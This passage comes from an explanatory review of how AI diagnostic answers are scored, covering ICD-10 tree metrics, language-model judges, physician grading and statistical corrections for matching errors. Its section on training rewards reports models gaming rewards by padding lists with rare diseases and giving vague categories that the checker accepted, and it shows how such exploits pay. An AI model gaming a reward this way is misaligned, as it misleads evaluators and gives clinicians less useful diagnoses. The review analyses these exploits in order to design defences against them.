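GPT-4o-mini also scores higher than Gemma3-12B only because of the match between chronic fatigue syndrome and dystonia. Without credit for that match, it would score 4/35, or 0.114, slightly less than Gemma3-12B. Until October 2022, the US codes (ICD-10-CM) put chronic fatigue syndrome in the chapter on symptoms, under R53.82, where it would have matched nothing, so scoring with an older edition would have reversed the order of the two models.

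### Similar names don't mean similar symptoms

A scorer could abandon the tree and base partial credit on the distance between two embeddings. Manoranjan and colleagues tested whether the CODER encoder, which they also use as a fallback for matching names, could support this kind of grading. They had planned to use CODER distance to choose wrong diagnoses ranging from nearly right to far-fetched.

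To check the idea, they built a symptom profile for each of 1,138 diseases in MedQA and 786 in DiagnosisArena, using a program to extract the signs, symptoms and test results from each disease's cases. For each disease, they then divided all the others into four equal bands, from nearest to farthest by CODER distance, and measured how similar the symptom profiles in each band were to that disease's.

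Distance in the tree and symptom similarity were almost unrelated, with Spearman rank correlations of 0.05 for MedQA and 0.08 for DiagnosisArena. Average similarity fell by 0.007 and 0.013, respectively, from the nearest band to the farthest. Because average similarity was only about 0.03, the nearest diseases were a little more alike in relative terms, but the difference was far too small to use for grading individual answers.

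The distances also make a poor scale for partial credit. If credit equaled cosine similarity, "hypotension" would earn 0.81 for a patient with hypertension, the opposite condition, and "acute kidney injury" would earn 0.64 for a patient with allergic rhinitis, an unrelated one. A scorer could rescale the credit so that unrelated pairs earn zero, but the answers would stay in the same order. Embeddings can help decide whether two names mean the same disease, but these results are evidence against using them to measure how wrong a diagnosis is.

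Comparing symptoms directly looks more promising. Manoranjan and colleagues eventually chose "unrelated" diseases partly by requiring that they share no symptom with the patient's case. An emergency physician on the team checked 350 cases and found only seven in which the chosen disease was closer than intended. This shows that symptom profiles can identify distant diseases, but not that they can rank near misses. Researchers could also use the same profiles to test distances in ICD-10.

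### How to score points without making a diagnosis

Partial credit also creates ways to score well with unhelpful answers. The simplest is to be vague. Suppose that bronchiectasis (J47) is the only reference diagnosis:

| Answer | Hierarchical F1 |
|---|---|
| Chronic lower respiratory disease (J40-J47) | 0.80 |
| Bronchitis (J40) | 0.67 |
| Respiratory disease (J00-J99) | 0.50 |
| Pneumonia (J18) | 0.33 |
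| Pulmonary embolism (I26) | 0 |

A doctor who has heard the patient cough learns almost nothing from the answer "respiratory disease", yet it scores higher than "pneumonia". Lim and colleagues' program could accept such an answer because its index includes chapter and block titles. It coded "tuberculosis" as block A15-A19 and "hypertension" as block I10-I1A.

The inventors of the formula wanted a vague but correct answer to beat a specific wrong one, and that is often reasonable. The difficulty is that it can also pay to be vague when the model has a good idea of the disease. Suppose a model knows that the disease is in the block J40-J47 and thinks bronchiectasis is the most likely, with probability q. All the candidates have three-character codes. Naming the block always earns 0.80, while naming bronchiectasis earns on average:

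q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.67

This is higher than 0.80 only if q is above 0.4. A model that gives bronchiectasis a 35% probability, and every other disease less, therefore has a higher expected score if it gives a broader answer than if it names bronchiectasis. A scorer can prevent this by rejecting any answer above the category level.

A different exploit works against the score that Guo and colleagues used for Dr. Assistant. Their recall takes the best match for each reference disease and gives 0.2 when the two disease codes share a first letter. A model that lists 21 diseases, one for each letter from A to U, will therefore get a recall of at least 0.2 for any patient with a disease or injury. The weakest model in their test, Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, scored 0.222 after five rounds of questioning.

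The trick of submitting 21 guesses results in low precision, because at most a few of them could receive any credit. But Guo and colleagues rely mainly on recall, because they worry more about missed diseases than false alarms. That is a good reason to tolerate one or two extra diagnoses, but not twenty.

### When the score becomes a training reward

These exploits matter more if a developer uses the score to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, and training makes the kinds that earn a high reward more likely. This can push the model towards vague answers or long lists even if it is never shown the formula.

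This has already happened with a different kind of reward. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a small model to diagnose pathology cases, with a larger language model checking its answers. They report that models earned rewards through two bad habits, adding rare diseases to every case and giving broad categories that the checker accepted as a match for many different diseases.

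To discourage long lists, the team divided the reward among the positions on the list. If the right diagnosis is in position i, the reward is:

e^(−i/τ) ÷ sum of e^(−j/τ) over every position j on the list

The constant τ controls how quickly the reward falls from one position to the next. The team set it to 1.5 once test results were available. At that value, a correct diagnosis earns 1 if it is the only answer and 0.50 if it comes first in a list of five. The rewards for all positions add up to 1, so a correct answer at a random position in a list of 21 would earn 0.05 on average.

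To catch vague answers, the team had the checker compare each answer with the reference differential, which lists the other diseases that the original doctors had considered and ruled out. An answer that matched most of them counted as too vague and received no credit and a 0.3-point penalty. "Lung disease", for example, would match all four of the other diseases on the bronchiectasis patient's list. Only 384 of the 959 training cases came with a differential, so the check wasn't available for the rest.

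Hua and colleagues also evaluated the finished model with three language models other than the one that checked its answers during training, and a human expert reviewed 50 cases. Using separate judges makes it harder for a model to score well just by exploiting the weaknesses of the checker it trained with.

Guo and colleagues trained Dr. Assistant using a language model's grades of its answers, not their ICD-10 score. The reward included a penalty for diagnoses missing from the medical guidelines used in training. Precision was higher without this penalty (0.519 against 0.472), even though the penalty should have made the lists more precise.

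A tree-based reward need not favour vague answers. In the patent study by Jiang and colleagues, a label has a part for each level of the tree, and the finer parts earn more points, so a model that stops at the top level loses the rest. Hierarchical F1, by contrast, tends to give vague answers higher precision because they contain fewer nodes that can be wrong.

### Would the treatment have been different?

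Instead of using a tree, a scorer can ask what would have happened to the patient. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation of large language models*, did this with 154 emergency patients at a hospital in Hangzhou. Two senior emergency physicians, who didn't know whether an answer came from a model or a junior doctor, graded the main diagnosis on a three-point scale:

- **2 points** for a correct diagnosis that includes all the major conditions
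- **1 point** for a nearly correct diagnosis if the difference would not have affected treatment, or for several suspected diagnoses of which one is right
- **0 points** if all the major diagnoses are wrong

DeepSeek-V3 scored 90.0% and the junior doctors 77.5%, apparently as a share of the maximum points. The gap in fully correct answers was wider, at 83.1% against 61.5%. If so, about 14% of DeepSeek-V3's answers and 32% of the doctors' earned one point, and this partial credit cut the gap from about 22 percentage points to 12.5.

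The one-point grade is hard to interpret because it covers both harmless errors that wouldn't affect treatment and cases where a doctor with several suspected diagnoses still has to find out which one is right. The grades are also less reproducible than a calculation on codes. The intraclass correlation between the two physicians ranged from 0.617 to 0.899, where 1 is perfect agreement, and a third physician helped settle large differences.

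Treatment and tree distance can disagree in both directions:

| Reference | Answer | Hierarchical F1 | Would treatment usually change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable angina (I20.0) | Stable angina (I20.8) | 0.75 | Yes, urgently |
| Upper respiratory tract infection (J06.9) | Acute pharyngitis (J02) | 0.57 | No |
| Pneumonia (J18) | Tuberculosis (A15) | 0 | Yes |
| Costochondritis (M94.0) | Musculoskeletal chest pain (R07.82) | 0 | No |

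Costochondritis is an inflammation where the ribs meet the breastbone. Doctors generally treat it with painkillers, as they would other chest pain from muscles or bones, but ICD-10 puts costochondritis and musculoskeletal chest pain in different chapters. Confusing the two is harmless, yet it gets the same score in the tree as mistaking pneumonia for tuberculosis, which could delay the right drugs and lead to unnecessary isolation.

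A treatment rule also has limits, because treatments change and vary between countries and patients. Two diseases with the same initial treatment may have very different outlooks, which matters to the patient.

### Giving more weight to dangerous diseases

Some mistakes are much more dangerous than others, but HDF1 doesn't account for this. In the rib fracture case, the reference differential also includes bronchitis, whooping cough, pulmonary embolism and heart attack. Lim and colleagues praise MedGemma-27B for listing both emergencies, pulmonary embolism and heart attack. Omitting heart attack would have lowered the model's score from 0.50 to 0.40, while omitting rib fracture instead would have lowered it to 0.36. The fall is larger for rib fracture because it has a longer code and because pulmonary embolism already covers the heart attack's chapter.

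Severity weights could correct this:

weighted recall = total weight of the reference diseases found ÷ total weight of all reference diseases

Suppose each of the two emergencies has a weight of 3 and each other disease has a weight of 1. If we count its "rib fracture" as correct, MedGemma has a weighted recall of 7/9, or 0.78. Missing heart attack would lower this to 0.44, while missing rib fracture would lower it only to 0.67. These weights are invented, but the severity grades that DDXPlus gives each of its 49 diseases could be a starting point for real ones.

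*TrustMed-RL* (2026) describes a training reward that distinguishes between types of error instead of diseases. A judge gives 1.0 for a full match, 0.85 if the core of the diagnosis is right and 0.50 for a partial match. The reward then uses the Tversky index, a relative of F1 that can penalise omissions and additions differently:

score = matches ÷ (matches + a × missed diseases + b × unsupported diseases)

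In *TrustMed-RL*, a is larger than b, so a missed disease lowers the score more than an unsupported one. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, for example, a model that finds three of four diseases and adds none scores 0.81. A model that finds all four and adds one wrong disease scores 0.93. Their F1 scores are closer, at 0.86 and 0.89.

The *TrustMed-RL* reward also depends on how the model reached its answer. A wrong diagnosis normally earns 0, but the model loses 0.05 if it ordered no tests before giving the wrong diagnosis. This discourages careless guessing, although the penalty is the same whether the model missed a cold or a heart attack.

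A simpler option is to report missed emergencies separately, so that a good average doesn't hide them. The measure would be the share of patients with a dangerous disease in the reference for whom the model leaves that disease off its list. In the rib fracture case, Gemma3-27B would be counted as missing an emergency because it left out heart attack. The measure needs a check on false alarms, since a model that listed heart attack and pulmonary embolism for everyone would never miss either.

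It also needs enough dangerous cases. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) reports results for high-risk patients separately, but its test has only two of them. The agent trained with the new method handled one of the two adequately in each of three training runs, scoring 0.50 each time. Two patients are too few to show much about its safety. Even a model that missed none of 100 emergencies could have a true miss rate of up to about 3%.

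### A crude rule that anyone can check

The best defence of tree-based scoring is that its faults are visible. Lim and colleagues object that a language-model judge applies unstated criteria, which can change with the model or the prompt. Their own score follows a fixed rule, so anyone with the published codes can recalculate 6/35 and find that part of it comes from matching chronic fatigue syndrome with dystonia. If a judge answered "yes, clinically related", readers could not trace the answer in this way.

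HDF1 is easy to check, but that doesn't make it clinically valid. Lim and colleagues have not yet tested whether a higher HDF1 means a more useful differential. For now, it is safer to read HDF1 as a measure of overlap in ICD-10 than of clinical judgement.

With a closed label set, a scoring rule can be both public and medically informed. The 49 diseases in DDXPlus give 49 × 48 = 2,352 ways to mistake one disease for another. Physicians could grade each mistake once by how much harm it would do, then publish the table. The direction would matter, since mistaking a heart attack for acid reflux is far more dangerous than the reverse. Scorers could then use the table for any answer among the 49 diseases and ICD-10 only for other answers.

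## Should a code, a physician or a language model decide the match?

A table of physician-graded mistakes could cover the 49 diseases in DDXPlus, but not a benchmark with thousands. In larger benchmarks, each answer needs its own comparison with the reference. A physician or a language model can judge the match, or a program can compare codes.

### How physicians grade a differential

Chan, Xu and Lv (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 100 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They graded each differential on a scale from an earlier study of GPT-4:

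| Score | Best suggestion on the list |
|---|---|
| 5 | The actual diagnosis |
| 4 | Something very close, but not exact |
| 3 | Something closely related that might have helped |
| 2 | Something related, but unlikely to help |
| 0 | Nothing close |

The scale, which has no score of 1, rates whether a suggestion would have helped the doctor, and codes don't record that. But only the best suggestion counts, so extra guesses can't lower the score. DeepSeek-R1 listed about 12 diagnoses per case, and GPT-4 had listed nine.

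Two of the authors graded every case, and the third settled disagreements. The two graders gave the same score in 72 cases out of 100. They would have agreed on some of these by chance, since about half the lists earned a 5. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.565, which they call moderate. It implies that chance alone would produce agreement in about 36% of cases.

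Disagreement on this scale matters most when different people grade the models under comparison. DeepSeek-R1's lists included the right diagnosis in 48% of cases. GPT-4's included it in 64% of a different set of 70 cases, scored by different graders. Both models still averaged 4.2, so the lists without the exact diagnosis must have averaged about 3.5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 2.8 for GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1's misses may have been closer to the right diagnosis, or its graders may have given a 4 where the earlier graders would have given a 5.

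*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) has the same weakness. One group of reviewers graded the answers of primary-care physicians and of a clinical AI system called Doctorina. Another group later graded the answers of ordinary language models, using the same references and definitions. The second group's four reviewers took 104, 26, 15 and 5 cases, so each case apparently had one reader. A gap between Doctorina and the language models could partly reflect who did the grading, and the size of that effect can't be estimated from one reading per case.

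The study's reviewers sensibly compared the text of each diagnosis and ignored any ICD-10 code submitted with it, so a correct name with a wrong code still counted. If the main diagnosis was wrong, they also recorded whether it matched a disease in the reference differential. This separates a reasonable alternative from a plain error without a disease tree.

### What the judge's prompt asks for

The simplest way to prompt a language-model judge is to request a yes or no. Lim and colleagues asked GPT-4o "Is our predicted diagnosis correct (y/n)?" and gave it no instructions on how to handle subtypes, broader names or complications.

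A judge can also compare two whole lists. In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 154,834 emergency visits that ended in hospital admission. Their judge, Qwen3.5-27B, pairs the model's diagnoses with the reference diagnoses and returns the number of pairs. That number, with the lengths of the two lists, gives precision and recall. Each diagnosis can be paired at most once, so a model can't earn credit twice by writing both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction".

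A third kind of prompt asks for a grade. The judge in *TrustMed-RL* chooses one of four levels for each pair:

| Level | Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.00 | The same disease, with all its details |
| Core | 0.85 | The same disease, with a missing or wrong detail such as subtype, cause or stage |
| Partial | 0.50 | Part of the reference diagnosis, such as the organism or a complication, but not the disease itself |
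| None | 0 | No valid match |

The *TrustMed-RL* judge gives no credit for a disease that merely affects the same organ as the correct one or belongs to the same broad family. Its near misses are answers that name the right disease but leave out a detail. HDF1 gives credit for a shared chapter, so a near miss can also be a different disease nearby in the tree.

The weights matter less in training than they seem to, because the training program combines them into a score for the whole answer and gives no diagnosis credit if that score is below 0.85. For a single diagnosis, a core match therefore normally gets as much credit as a full match, and a partial match gets none. An answer that adds one unsupported diagnosis to a fully correct one scores 1 ÷ (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.77, so it also gets no credit.

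### Was the judge wrong about pharyngitis?

Lim and colleagues use the daycare worker's case to show how ambiguous a judge's matching can be. GPT-4o, the judge, accepted "acute pharyngitis" (J02) as a match for upper respiratory tract infection (J06.9).

The verdict is medically defensible. Pharyngitis is an inflammation of the throat, and both codes belong to the block J00-J06, "Acute upper respiratory infections". J06.9 covers such infections when no site is specified, so acute pharyngitis can count as a more specific name for that diagnosis. The answer would be correct under a rule that accepts narrower names, like the one in Note2Chat, but not under one that requires the same disease. However, an infection confined to the throat wouldn't explain this patient's blocked nose and productive cough.

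The fault therefore lies more in the prompt than in the verdict, because the prompt didn't specify which of these rules to apply. Without a stated rule, it is also hard to check whether the judge was consistent. Gemma3-4B's list included sinusitis, another infection in the same block, and a judge that accepts narrower names should accept sinusitis too, but Lim and colleagues mention only the verdict on pharyngitis.

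Writing the rule down helps only if the judge follows it. *TrustMed-RL* tests this on 100 pairs of disease names, using reconstructions of the judges from two other projects, RareArena and MeDxAgent. The RareArena judge's verdict matched its own rule for 79 pairs, and the MeDxAgent judge's for 88. RareArena's rule gives no credit when the answer is a subtype of the reference, but the judge gave no credit for only 5 of the 20 such pairs.

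### Two judges can agree on the count but not on the match

Li and colleagues checked their judge against a second, independent judge. The two found the same number of matches for 89.7% of 6,975 pairs of lists, and their counts differed by at most one for 99.9%. They also checked the judge against a manual review of 100 pairs, which gave the same count for 94. With a sample of that size, the true rate of agreement is probably between 88% and 97%.

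However, two judges can report the same count without accepting the same matches. Suppose the reference diagnoses are pneumonia and heart failure, and a model answers "lung infection" and "fluid overload". One judge might accept only the first answer and another only the second. Both would count one match, although they disagree about both diagnoses.

A swap like this doesn't affect overall precision or recall, which depend only on the count, but it matters when researchers want to know which diseases a model found. Li and colleagues also report recall for six emergencies, including sepsis and stroke, and agreement on counts is weak evidence that those figures are reliable.

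Two judges would also often agree on counts by chance, because the reference lists average only 1.4 diagnoses and the count is usually 0, 1 or 2. A kappa would have corrected for that. The correlation between the two judges' F1 scores was 0.81, which looks less impressive than the 89.7% agreement.

The simplest remedy is to have the judge list the pairs it matched. The *TrustMed-RL* prompt requests this list, so a reader can see which diagnosis received credit.

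### Do judges agree with physicians?

On narrow tasks, a language model and a physician can agree very well. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 carried out several small checks, such as finding the position of a given diagnosis in a list. An experienced clinician reviewed the results, and every check had a precision of at least 0.95 and a recall of at least 0.96. But because only one clinician reviewed them, we can't know how often a second would have disagreed.

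*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) compared a "jury" of three language models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with a second set of physicians. Panels of two specialists first wrote reference diagnoses for 300 patients at a Johannesburg hospital, then graded one language model's answer to each case from 1 to 5. The jury used the same scale. For 30 cases, a different panel of physicians also graded the answer. Like the jury, this panel saw the reference diagnosis and the model's answer but not the patient's records.

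| Agreement with the first panel | Jury | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Main diagnosis, rank correlation | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Main diagnosis, kappa | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Differential, rank correlation | 0.52 | 0.11 |

The jury's ranking of the answers was closer to the first panel's than the other specialists' ranking was. The jury and the specialists had about the same kappa with the first panel. The human figures are imprecise, because with 30 cases a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with true values from about 0.05 to 0.66. Bassett and colleagues adjusted the jury's scores to fit the panels' scores. This hardly affects a rank correlation, but it would tend to raise a kappa calculated from the adjusted scores.

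Physicians' reference diagnoses can also be wrong, so a mismatch with one is not always the model's mistake. For the 20 cases in which the panels and the language models disagreed most, Bassett and colleagues showed both diagnoses to more senior specialists. Overall, the specialists favoured the models' combined diagnosis over the first panel's.

Judges do much worse on difficult pairs. For *TrustMed-RL*, two senior physicians and two language models labelled the 200 pairs of diagnoses on which language-model judges disagreed most. The team kept 139 pairs for which at least two of the four, including at least one physician, had agreed on a label. Eight judges matched these labels in 42% to 55% of the pairs. The figures are low because of how the pairs were chosen, and they don't apply to ordinary cases. One physician and one language model were enough to set a label, so the reference isn't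 purely medical opinion.

A language model judge that agrees with clinicians on one kind of question won't necessarily agree with them on another. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judges with clinicians, in which the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria. Combining several judges helped only a little. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, but agreement varied widely between tasks, scoring rules and models. A judge validated on the quality of treatment advice, for example, therefore needs a new test before it decides whether two disease names match.

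### A matcher trained on physicians' votes

*How to Evaluate Medical AI* (Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues, 2025) combined codes, physicians and language models. Three medical experts voted on whether pairs of diagnoses matched, and the team trained a program on 4,833 of these pairs. The program's inputs include yes/no verdicts from five language models, embedding similarities, overlap in wording, and whether the two names map to the same three-character ICD-10 category.

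On 1,469 other pairs, the program had an accuracy of 98%, a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.90. Given these figures, roughly a tenth of the pairs must have been true matches, so a program that always answered "no" would have been about 90% accurate. Precision and recall are therefore more informative than accuracy. About one in ten of the matches the program reported was wrong, and it missed about one in ten of the real ones. These results may be slightly too high, because the team chose the five language models from 20 candidates by their performance on the same test pairs.

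In one published example, the program matched pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection of the female reproductive organs, with interstitial cystitis, a painful bladder condition. None of the experts' written criteria seems to cover this pair. The diagnoses were originally in Russian, so a translation error may explain the match.

The study's main purpose was to compare language models with physicians when the physicians themselves disagree. Seven resident physicians each gave three diagnoses for 360 medical conversations. The team then calculated a ratio:

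relative score = average agreement between model and physicians ÷ average agreement between physicians

A score above 1 means the model agrees with the physicians more than they agree with one another. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.15 for its first diagnosis and 1.16 for all three, while Llama-405B scored 0.88 and 0.92.

A model can be scored by dividing its average agreement with physicians by the physicians' average agreement with one another. This is fairer than treating one physician's answer as the truth, but a careless physician can inflate the ratio. Suppose seven physicians all agree with one another 60% of the time and a model agrees with each of them 60% of the time, which gives a score of 1. Now replace one physician with someone who never agrees with the model or the other physicians. That physician is in 1 of the 7 model–physician pairs but 6 of the 21 physician–physician pairs. The model's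 average falls to 51% and the physicians' to 43%, so the model's score rises to 1.2 although its answers haven't changed.

### Missing causes and stages

In many borderline matches, the disease is right but its cause, subtype or stage is missing. Kopanichuk and colleagues told their judges to accept a pair if one diagnosis is a more specific form of the other or gives its stage. Li and colleagues also accept pairs that differ only in specificity.

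*ClinBench-HPB* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is stricter. It has 337 cases of liver, pancreatic and biliary disease. A judge decides whether an answer covers each reference diagnosis by considering site, disease mechanism, cause, timing, test results and treatment. If the judge rejects a match, a second judge can overturn the decision. Accepted matches aren't rechecked, so the second step can correct wrongful rejections but not wrongful acceptances.

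Codes record these details inconsistently. ICD-10 has separate subcategories for the stages of chronic kidney disease but none for the stages of lung cancer, so comparing codes will reveal a wrong stage of kidney disease but not of lung cancer.

The *EarlyDx* paper criticises codes for losing detail. Its 13,172 distinct diagnosis titles shrink to 2,152 three-character categories. One category, S62 (fractures of the wrist and hand), covers 210 titles. But the titles are ICD titles, so much of the loss comes from shortening the codes to three characters. The benchmark's judge also loses some of this detail, because it accepts "wrist fracture" for a fracture of one particular bone.

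A judge's strictness about details can change a model's score more than any other choice in this section. *TrustMed-RL* reports two accuracies for the same answers to 2,500 cases. The first counts both core and full matches as correct, and the second counts only full matches.

| Model | Core or full match | Full match only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.2% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.9% | 20.8% |
| TrustMed-RL (8B) | 37.1% | 15.3% |
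| HealthGPT-Pro-27B | 34.5% | 18.1% |

GPT-5 leads GPT-4o by 16 points under the lenient rule and by one point under the strict one, and the last two models change places between the rules. GPT-5 evidently finds the right disease more often but leaves out or misstates a detail in more than half of its correct answers. Both columns are correct, but a paper that printed only one would mislead readers about how the models compare.

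### What happens when the judge is replaced

A benchmark may stay in use after its original judge model has been replaced, because companies withdraw old models and researchers prefer new ones. *TrustMed-RL* shows how much a change of judge can matter. The team gave eight judges the same instructions and the same 100 pairs of rare diseases, built from relations in the Orphanet catalogue. The next table shows the average credit that four of the judges gave, with the credit that the scoring rule calls for in the first row.

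| Judge | Synonyms | Subtype given for the broader disease | Wrong subtype of the right disease | Different disease in the same small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1.000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.485 | 0.340 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.935 | 0.730 | 0.000 | 0.085 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.993 | 0.772 | 0.340 | 0.085 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.993 | 0.830 | 0.645 | 0.220 |

If a benchmark replaced GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 5 as its judge, an answer with the wrong subtype would go from no credit to an average of 0.645. Models tested after the change would seem better at diagnosis than those tested before it, even if their answers were identical.

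To reduce these differences, the team added a check against three disease vocabularies. If they show that two names are synonyms or closely related, the program raises the judge's credit to a fixed minimum. The check cut the average error on the 100 pairs from 0.057–0.392, depending on the judge, to 0.017–0.037. This test favours the check because Orphanet supplied both the pairs and some of the information the check uses. On the 139 difficult pairs, the check made little difference and slightly increased the error of three judges. It also appears to have given undeserved credit to two of the ten pairs of different diseases from the same group.

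Keeping the judge fixed is safer. *EarlyDx* uses a specific version of an open-weight model, which no company can withdraw, and stores its verdicts. If a judge has to change, researchers can run the old and new judges on the same saved answers and publish the difference. Even a fixed model's verdicts can vary between runs. In the tests, the judges gave the same verdict in all three runs for 98 of the 100 pairs under the RareArena rules and 93 under the MeDxAgent rules.

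### Cost, and the language model inside the codes

| | Physician | Language-model judge | Code comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High for every answer | Low for every answer | Low after mapping |
| Repeatability | Moderate agreement between graders | High if the model and prompt are fixed | Exact once the codes are fixed |
| Transparency | Good if graders give reasons | Poor for a bare yes or no, better with listed pairs | Every step is open to checking |
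| Causes and stages | Can weigh them for each patient | Depends on the prompt and on whether the judge follows it | Only those that have a code |
| Drift | New graders | New model or prompt | New edition or mapping program |

Language models are appealing as judges largely because they are faster and cheaper than physicians. Bassett and colleagues limited the panel review to 300 of their 539 cases to save time and money. The panels produced 330 sets of grades, while the jury made more than 10,000 evaluations.

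For H-DDx, checking all 80,300 diagnoses against the reference at ten seconds each would take a physician about 223 hours. Checking one code for each of the 4,905 distinct names would take about 14 hours at the same speed, though choosing a code may take longer than saying yes or no. Once the table of names and codes exists, each later comparison takes almost no work.

Comparing codes still involves a language model. In H-DDx, GPT-4o chose the code for each diagnosis name, and it could misread a name just as it could when acting as a judge. But a clinician can find a mistake in the shared table of codes and correct it for every model at once. Researchers could store a judge's verdicts in a similar table, with one entry for each pair of names.

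An evaluation can also use codes and a judge together and send physicians only the pairs on which they disagree. Acute pharyngitis and URTI would be one such pair, because the judge accepted it but the codes differ. Physicians would still need to check a random sample of the other pairs, since both methods can make the same mistake. That risk is higher when one model does both the coding and the judging, as GPT-4o did in H-DDx.

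## How do matching errors change the final score?

Physicians, language-model judges and code comparisons all reject some right answers, which lowers a model's measured accuracy, and accept some wrong ones, which raises it. These errors seldom cancel out exactly, but researchers can estimate both kinds from a sample that clinicians have checked and then correct the score.

### From true accuracy to measured accuracy

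Suppose a model's first diagnosis is right in a share p of cases. The matcher (the person or program that decides whether two diagnoses match) recognises a share s of the right answers and accepts a share f of the wrong ones. Then:

measured accuracy = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose a model gets 40% of diagnoses right (p = 0.40), and the matching step accepts 93% of the right answers (s = 0.93) and 2% of the wrong ones (f = 0.02). The final score is then 0.372 + 0.012 = 0.384. Missed matches lower the score by 2.8 percentage points, and false matches raise it by 1.2. The value of s is close to the mapping accuracy that Lim and colleagues measured on 101 names. The value of f is invented, because their test didn't measure how often two different diseases get the same code.

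The same matcher can make one model look worse and another look better. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point where the two errors cancel:

p = f ÷ (f + 1 − s)

In the example, the measured score equals the true accuracy at 0.02 ÷ 0.09, or 22%. A model with a true accuracy below 22% scores too high, and one above it scores too low. The gap between any two models is multiplied by s − f, so a true lead of 10 points becomes 9.1. The models stay in the same order if s and f are the same for all of them.

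Matching errors affect top-5 accuracy differently from top-1 accuracy because the matcher has five chances per case to accept a wrong answer. If it accepts 2% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, it accepts at least one of five wrong answers in 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% of cases. A model whose true top-5 accuracy is 40% would then score about 43%. The same matcher can therefore understate top-1 accuracy and overstate top-5 accuracy.

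### Working back to the true accuracy

If s and f are known, the formula can be turned round:

p = (measured accuracy − f) ÷ (s − f)

In the example, (0.384 − 0.02) ÷ 0.91 gives back 0.40. Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges.

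In practice, s and f are themselves estimates, and the margin of error has to reflect that. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, Lee and colleagues use:

standard error = √[m(1 − m)/n + p² × s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/n₀] ÷ (s − f)

Here m is the measured accuracy, n is the number of test cases, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of right and wrong answers that clinicians checked. With 730 cases and 100 checked answers of each kind, the corrected accuracy of 40% has a margin of error of about 4.8 points. If s and f were known exactly, it would be 3.9 points. Even an unlimited number of test cases would leave a margin of 2.8 points, and only checking more answers could reduce it.

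*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, applied this correction to results from 65,704 pairs of items. GPT-5.4 judged whether the items in each pair, which came from different reviewers, were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of the 94 others. The study's confidence intervals allowed for uncertainty in both these rates and the sample of papers. The correction can be large when true matches are rare. With these error rates, a measured match rate of 5% would fall to about 2%.

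Another method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the score without s or f. Clinicians check a random sample of one model's answers, and the correction is the difference between their acceptance rate and the matcher's on that sample. If the matcher accepts 77 of 200 answers and the clinicians accept 80, the matcher's score on the sample is 1.5 points too low, so a measured 38.4% becomes 39.9%.

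Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. But Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased if the checked answers differ from the test answers, for example because a larger share of them are right. Rogan-Gladen is not biased by such a difference as long as s and f stay the same. The choice between the two methods depends on whether clinicians can check a new sample of answers for every model.

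### What a check of 101 names can show

The H-DDx mapping program coded 94 of 101 names correctly, which gives a 95% range of 86.4% to 96.6%. This is a Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a share. For an observed share x among n checks, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

[x + z²/2n ± z√(x(1 − x)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If f is 0.02 and s is anywhere in the range for H-DDx, a measured accuracy of 38.4% could correspond to a true accuracy between 38.5% and 43.1%. Estimating s to within two percentage points would take about 625 names.

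The more familiar method, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, fails when a small check finds no mistakes. Manoranjan and colleagues found no errors in the 30 pairs they checked, so this method would give a range of 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns about this false certainty and tests the Wilson interval as an alternative. For samples below about 100, Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also advises against bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data.

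Accuracy across distinct names can differ greatly from accuracy across answers, because some names appear more often than others. Suppose models write "pneumonia" 91 times and nine rarer names once each. A program that miscodes three of the rare names is right for 70% of names but 97% of answers. A program that miscodes only "pneumonia" is right for 90% of names but 9% of answers. In H-DDx, each distinct name appeared about 16 times on average, and Lim and colleagues don't report accuracy weighted by how often each name appeared. One name appears twice in their list of errors, so the 101 names may not all have been different.

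In *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis*, two clinical experts reviewed 400 outputs that a program had failed to map, 100 from each of four language models. They didn't know which model had produced each output or what the right answer was. Some outputs were sampled at random from all occurrences, so common failures appeared more often, and others were drawn from a list of distinct names.

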